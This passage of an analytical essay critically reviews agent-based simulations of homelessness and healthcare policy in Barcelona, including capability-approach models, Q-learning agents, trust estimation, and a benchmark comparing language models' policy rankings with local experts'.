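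There is a stronger case for using the model to compare laws before they take effect. Governments usually assess benefits and penalties separately, but people at the bottom live under all of them at once. A simulation can test every combination with little computation (this one took 640 runs) and show who is left out. For instance, unemployment benefit alone left only homeless agents in the lowest group. Adding minimum income and housing gave those agents homes, but that group's share of all agents fell only from 7.9% to 7.0%. An official could look for the reason in the model's rules, which are all written down.

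AIReF, Spain's independent fiscal watchdog, has asked for a review of how the minimum vital income fits with other benefits. Lorente (2026) reports in *La mitad de perceptores del ingreso mínimo vital cobra otra ayuda pública* that 51% of the households that received it in 2024 also received at least one other benefit, and 16% received two or more. An agent-based model is a reasonable way to work out how overlapping rules affect different households, provided that the coded rules resemble the real ones.

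### Who actually gets the minimum vital income

In the simulations, every eligible agent receives the minimum income, which is an important difference from the real benefit. Lorente writes that, in July 2026, AIReF reported that 52% of those eligible for the minimum vital income don't apply for it. The figure was only slightly higher in 2023, at 56%. That year, 342,856 of the 951,702 eligible households received the benefit, according to Crónica Económica. The local newspaper La Voz de Ibiza writes that the problem is worst in the Balearic Islands, where 67% of eligible households did not apply in 2024, and that the situation is similar in Catalonia, which includes Barcelona.

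The benefit reaches 21.3% of households at risk of poverty and would reach only 54.6% even if everyone applied, according to AIReF calculations reported by El Cronista.

More realistic take-up would probably not change the paper's main results much, because minimum income did no good in the simulation even when every eligible agent received it. That result looks even stranger given that Spain's ministry credits the real benefit, which doesn't reach everyone eligible, with helping to bring the poverty rate down to 19.7% in 2024, the lowest in a decade. The ministry is not a neutral judge of its own policy, and other things also affect the poverty rate, but it would still be surprising if a benefit that reached everyone eligible had no effect.

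The AABM also leaves out the possibility that the benefit may discourage work. AIReF found that receiving it lowers the probability of working by three percentage points, or 12%, according to Ara's *Receiving the minimum living wage reduces the likelihood of working*. In the AABM, employed agents have to go to work whatever they receive.

Spain is moving slightly closer to the model's assumption. People who have used up their unemployment benefit and can't find work can now get the minimum vital income without applying, according to the Spanish government (La Moncloa, *In June, the Minimum Basic Income reached more than 2.6 million people*, 2026). *Determinants of IMV take-up among homeless people in Spain* goes further and suggests paying it automatically through a negative income tax, under which the tax office pays people whose income is low enough. Public bodies would have to share their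 data, and the income tax system would have to include everyone, however little they earn. Norm 2 is closer to that proposal than to Spain's current benefit.

The assumption of perfect take-up matters most for the hypothesis about aporophobia. According to a United Nations report on discrimination against people in poverty, this discrimination discourages them from claiming benefits and is a major reason why they miss out on their rights. Some don't claim because they fear officials will treat them badly. If so, contempt for the poor makes redistribution less effective in the way the 2022 proposal suggested, but the AABM excludes this effect by paying everyone who qualifies.

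La Voz de Ibiza reports that AIReF blames complicated procedures and poor coordination, so discrimination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A version of the model could make each agent's probability of claiming depend on both paperwork and expected treatment, but the team would need survey data to separate their effects.

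## Later models of homelessness, healthcare and language-model advice

Curto and her colleagues have since stopped judging laws by how evenly money is distributed. The Gini coefficient has limits, and wealth itself is a poor guide to what a homeless person can do. Primary care in Barcelona is a public service, but people who are not registered as residents cannot use it, and an extra €700 would not change that. To represent such barriers, the team turned to the capability approach, which judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be.

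### Resources and opportunities

Amartya Sen developed the capability approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum added a list of ten central capabilities that everyone needs for a life with dignity. The list includes bodily health, play, affiliation (living with others and having their respect) and control over one's environment, which covers political participation and the right to seek work.

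In *Agent-based Modeling Meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025) use a bicycle to explain the capability approach's terms. The bicycle is a resource. Whether its owner can ride it depends on conversion factors, which may be personal (a disability), social (a law against cycling) or environmental (snow). If none of these prevents the owner from riding to work, doing so is a capability, and if the owner does ride to work, it is also a functioning. Someone who could ride but prefers to walk has the same capability as a keen cyclist but different needs and values, which the paper calls choice factors.

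Outsiders often see only the functioning. They may see that a sick man never goes to the doctor without knowing whether he doesn't want to go or the clinic won't admit him. If these two cases look the same, it is easier to blame poor people for their poverty, as in the argument behind the 2022 proposal.

Laws and discrimination count as social conversion factors. Aguilera, Osman and Curto criticise an earlier capability-based simulation for relying entirely on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which the AABM also relied on. They object that the capability approach treats every central capability as essential and has no ranking that applies to everyone.

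### Laws as transition probabilities

A Markov decision process describes choice in terms of the states a person can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for the result. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and not on how the person got there. The paper matches these elements to the capability approach, and its main example is a sick person who may or may not be registered:

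| Capability approach | Markov decision process | The sick person |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, personal characteristics | States | Sick, registered or not; primary care exists |
| Conversion factors | Transition probabilities | The law on who can use primary care |
| Capabilities | Possible actions | Able to get treatment |
| Missing capabilities | Impossible actions | Unable to get treatment |
| Choice factors | Rewards | Is in pain, values health |
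| Functionings | Actions carried out | Gets treatment or goes without |

In the model, treatment improves a person's health and brings a reward of +10, while going without it worsens their health and brings a reward of −10. A registered person can do either, so she chooses treatment and recovers. The law makes treatment impossible for an unregistered person, so he gets sicker. Since treatment would be worth +10 to him too, changing his motives wouldn't help, but changing the law would let him get treatment and recover.

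The example uses only probabilities of 0 and 1. The framework also allows values in between, which would suit a clinic where some receptionists turn away patients without papers and others let them in.

The hardest part of the framework is still open. Agents have short-term rewards for meeting urgent needs and long-term rewards for pursuing what they value, and they choose the action *a* that maximises

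Q_short(*s*, *a*) ⊕ Q_long(*s*, *a*)

Each Q is the total reward an agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ⊕ combines the two in a way that Aguilera, Osman and Curto had yet to define. They give the example of someone who urgently needs shelter but stays away from social services because of a value such as security. They provisionally hold that values prevail over needs, which would be an odd rule when a need is as urgent as a freezing person's need for shelter. The AABM multiplied importance by urgency, so a sufficiently urgent need could prevail.

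### Healthcare and registration

The planned case study was healthcare in Barcelona's Raval neighbourhood. Salut Sense Llar, an organisation of doctors who treat homeless people, says exclusion from primary care is one of the main problems homeless people face. Without primary care, their illnesses can get worse until they need emergency care.

Aguilera, Curto and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Trusting Agents?*, turned this into a working simulation. Under the rule they study, unregistered people must engage with a social worker and complete registration before they can use primary care. The July 2025 version has two equally sick agents, one registered and one not, on a 6-by-6 grid with social services, primary care and emergency care at the edges. Health has four levels. An episode ends when an agent is healthy or when its health reaches the minimum and it goes to hospital.

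The agents learn by trial and error through Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate, called Q, of the long-term reward for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate a fifth of the way towards the reward it received plus 0.99 times its highest estimate for the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, at first 10% of the time, in case another action is better. Agents gain points for actions that restore capabilities and lose 100 points for going to hospital, far more than any action can gain them.

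Both agents learned to recover within the 300 training episodes. The unregistered agent took about 150 episodes and incurred heavy penalties during them. Those penalties are a by-product of a learning method that repeats the same illness many times, which doesn't happen to real patients, so they don't predict hospital admissions.

After training, the registered agent recovered with two primary care visits. The unregistered agent needed seven actions, five of them visits. At €30 a visit, treating both agents cost €210, compared with €120 without the registration rule, so the rule added three visits, or €90. As the agents started equally sick, the extra visits presumably mean that the unregistered agent's health declined while it was registering, or that the total includes failed attempts to see a doctor. If they were failed attempts, €30 is probably too much to charge for each. But the comparison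 also leaves out the cost of the social workers' time, which would make the rule more expensive.

Each hospital admission costs €1,000, as much as 33 primary care visits, so opening primary care would save money mainly by preventing admissions. But neither trained agent goes to hospital, because in the July version a social worker with time to help is always nearby. Registration only delays these agents, whereas a real patient might give up or collapse before completing it.

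Aguilera and colleagues also score each central capability according to which actions are possible:

Capability = Σ αₖ*a*ₖ / Σ |αₖ|

Here *a*ₖ is 1 if an agent can perform action *k* and 0 if it can't. The weight αₖ comes from experts and is negative for actions that damage the capability. Suppose, with invented weights, that bodily health depends on seeing a doctor (1) and talking to a social worker (0.5). An agent that can only talk to a social worker scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Registration lets it see a doctor too, which raises its score to 1.

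Opening primary care to everyone would therefore improve the score by definition, before anyone saw a doctor. Supporters of the capability approach would accept this, since they value the opportunity itself. The simulation isn't necessary to show this improvement, but it is useful for estimating the effects on health and spending.

### Estimating trust

The January 2026 revision has 8 or 16 homeless agents and 15 social workers on a 7-by-7 grid, and compares runs with the policy on and off. Homeless agents now differ in how much they trust social workers and how readily they engage with them. Unlike in the AABM, an agent can miss out on help by avoiding a social worker who could arrange it.

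Aguilera and colleagues estimate trust with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and works out how to behave. The inverse problem is to start with behaviour and work out what rewards or other characteristics would explain it. There is usually more than one explanation, since someone who walks past a social worker may distrust her or may just be in a hurry. The Bayesian version gives each explanation a probability:

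P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(θ)

θ is a possible setting of the agent's parameters, such as its level of trust, and D is its observed behaviour. P(θ) is how probable that setting seemed beforehand, and P(D | θ) is the probability that an agent with that setting would behave as observed.

For illustration, suppose that half of all agents are trusting and accept 80% of a social worker's approaches, and the other half are distrustful and accept 20%. One agent accepts the first three approaches and refuses the fourth. A trusting agent would do this with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102, and a distrustful one with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.006. There is therefore about a 94% chance that the agent is trusting.

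The team calibrated the model on synthetic data it had generated itself. This can show whether the method recovers the trust levels used to produce the data, a useful check before applying it to real people. But it doesn't measure how much homeless people in Barcelona trust social workers.

Aguilera and colleagues conclude that building trust between homeless people and social workers could reduce health inequity. This is plausible, but it follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. If unregistered agents can reach primary care only through a social worker, those that avoid social workers will stay sick. An official deciding whether to hire more street teams would need to know the size of the effect, which depends on real levels of trust. The model also treats trust as a property of the homeless agents. If people mistrust social workers because officials have treated them with contempt,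 the model includes a consequence of aporophobia but not the aporophobia itself.

The revised model's population is still very small, with at most 16 homeless agents. The July version called for at least 500 in future work, and 1,063 people were sleeping rough in Barcelona in 2022. With 15 social workers for so few homeless agents, the model is unlikely to produce the queues and overstretched teams that a real policy would face.

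### Language models as policy advisers

Le Coz and colleagues wanted to know whether language models give the same advice on homelessness as local experts. With experts' help, they wrote an example scenario about Barcelona, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate others, which researchers and experts reviewed. The benchmark has 170 scenarios, with 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and ten not tied to any city. In each scenario, a non-profit must choose among four policies, each labelled with the capabilities it would restore.

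The first Barcelona scenario is about how to spend €24 million of EU recovery money. The options are 92 container homes near Plaça de les Glòries, permanent flats in neighbouring towns, 600 rent vouchers with job coaching, and a community land trust with cooperative flats and urban farms.

Six language models acted as policymakers: Granite 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1. All were available by spring 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Apart from Granite, they made the same first choice about 70–80% of the time. They agreed less on how to rank all four options. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was between 0.31 and 0.65 for each pair of models.

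Two experts for each of Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend ranked the options in ten scenarios for their city and in the ten general ones. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' first choice in 50–55% of local cases, while the experts matched each other in only 20–50%. Picking at random would give 25%. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to agree with the experts more often than chance, but there was no settled expert opinion for it to match. Ten scenarios per city is also a very small sample, and random choices would match an expert's on five or more of them about 8% of the time.

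When they disagreed with GPT-4.1, experts often chose policies that would help people plan their own lives or belong to a community, such as skills training and peer support. GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protect life and health. For people living in their cars in South Bend, it chose a monitored car park, while the expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms.

In a Johannesburg scenario about open drug use, by contrast, the expert chose a surge in "broken windows" policing, which targets minor disorder. GPT-4.1 ranked that option last and chose a supervised drug consumption site. Penalties for people living on the street count as aporophobic in the AABM, so agreement with an expert is not a reliable sign that a policy treats poor people well.

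Le Coz and colleagues argue that testing GPT-4.1 on scenarios it helped write is not circular, because ranking policies is a different task from inventing them. They are mostly right, since GPT-4.1 wrote all four options and so can't simply favour its own work, though it may have written more persuasive descriptions of the policies it would rank highly. A bigger limitation is that the experts could only rank the four policies they were given, and some might have preferred a fifth.

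The advice may also be unstable. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' rankings of real homeless households were inconsistent between runs, between models and with official vulnerability scores.

### Running the advice through the AABM

Le Coz and colleagues then compared GPT-4.1's choices with an expert's in the AABM. They used three Barcelona scenarios in which the two had disagreed. Each simulation had 80 agents and lasted 1,450 steps, or about two months, and the team compared ten runs with each policy against ten without it. The table gives the change in homeless agents' average need satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1:

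| Scenario | Policy chosen by | Physiological | Safety | Belonging | Esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 | +0.019 | +0.032 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 1 | Expert | −0.004 | +0.026 | −0.036 | +0.027 |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 | +0.012 | +0.031 | +0.012 | +0.036 |
| 3 | Expert | +0.011 | +0.030 | +0.009 | +0.035 |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | +0.014 | +0.031 | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| 5 | Expert | +0.002 | +0.029 | −0.016 | +0.033 |

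GPT-4.1's policies scored higher in all twelve comparisons, though by no more than 0.003 in scenario 3. The reported significance tests compare each policy with having no policy, not with the competing policy. In these tests, GPT-4.1's policies clearly improved safety and esteem in every scenario, but physiological needs and belonging only in scenario 1.

These numbers are weak evidence about the policies, because the AABM relies on another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to estimate what each policy would do, and the results partly reflect those estimates. DeepSeek-R1 reads the policy and edits the satisfaction matrix, the table of how well each action meets each need. Its instructions are to identify the needs that the policy improves most, make at least two to four changes, typically of 0.01 to 0.03, and never return the matrix unchanged. Even a useless policy therefore has an effect, and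 an excellent one can't have a much larger effect.

Edits of this size can still change behaviour, because agents always take the highest-scoring action. In the earlier example, the hungry agent chose the grocery, which scored 0.86, over the reception centre, which scored 0.82. If DeepSeek-R1 raised the centre's values for food and shelter by 0.03 each, the centre would score 0.53 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.6 = 0.862 and the agent would go there instead.

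The matrix can't represent most of what distinguishes the policies. Its eleven actions don't include living in a flat or paying rent. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 could represent 92 container homes as a slightly better reception centre, but the matrix can't record the number of homes or the €24 million. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that the AABM can simulate only some of the benchmark's policies.

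The results also suggest that the content of the policies made little difference to some needs. All the policies raised safety scores by about 0.03 and esteem scores by 0.03 to 0.04. Even with no policy, these scores were implausibly high for people without homes, which left little room for improvement. Homeless agents averaged about 0.96 for safety, which includes employment and financial security, and 0.94 for esteem.

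Belonging is the exception, since the gaps in scenarios 1 and 5 are too large to be due to chance. Because DeepSeek-R1 was prompted for improvements, the expert's policies probably lowered belonging indirectly, by changing which actions the agents took. Leisure is the only action in the matrix that satisfies the need for friendship, so an agent that chose another action instead would not meet that need.

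A simple test would be to give DeepSeek-R1 an irrelevant policy, such as repainting the city's buses, and see whether the agents' lives improve by a similar amount. Experts could also edit the matrix themselves without knowing who chose each policy.

The scoring method may also have favoured GPT-4.1. Le Coz and colleagues base their benchmark on capabilities, which they contrast with Maslow's focus on material needs, but the AABM scores policies by Maslow's needs. Its matrix has no row for giving homeless people a say in decisions, which some of the experts' choices aimed to do.

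### Other cities and practical use

The benchmark covers other cities as well as Barcelona, but the simulation covers only Barcelona. Le Coz and colleagues leave simulating the other cities to future work. No expert ranked the Macau scenarios, and the team tested the language models only in English, which is not the main language in every city.

Organisations' help in building the models is better documented than any use of the results. Aguilera and colleagues did the healthcare work at the request of non-profit and governmental organisations. Arrels Fundació, Salut Sense Llar, city council advisers and social services specialists contributed. The 2025 papers link the work to a proposed law on urgent measures against homelessness, then under discussion.

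Le Coz and colleagues write that their findings are informing policy discussions in all four cities, but they don't identify a law, budget or programme that changed as a result. For the healthcare model, too, the documented role of charities and officials is to supply questions and expertise. Aguilera and colleagues called its first version a proof of concept. The revised version has at most 16 homeless agents and uses synthetic data on trust, so its results are also far from enough to decide a vote on the bill.
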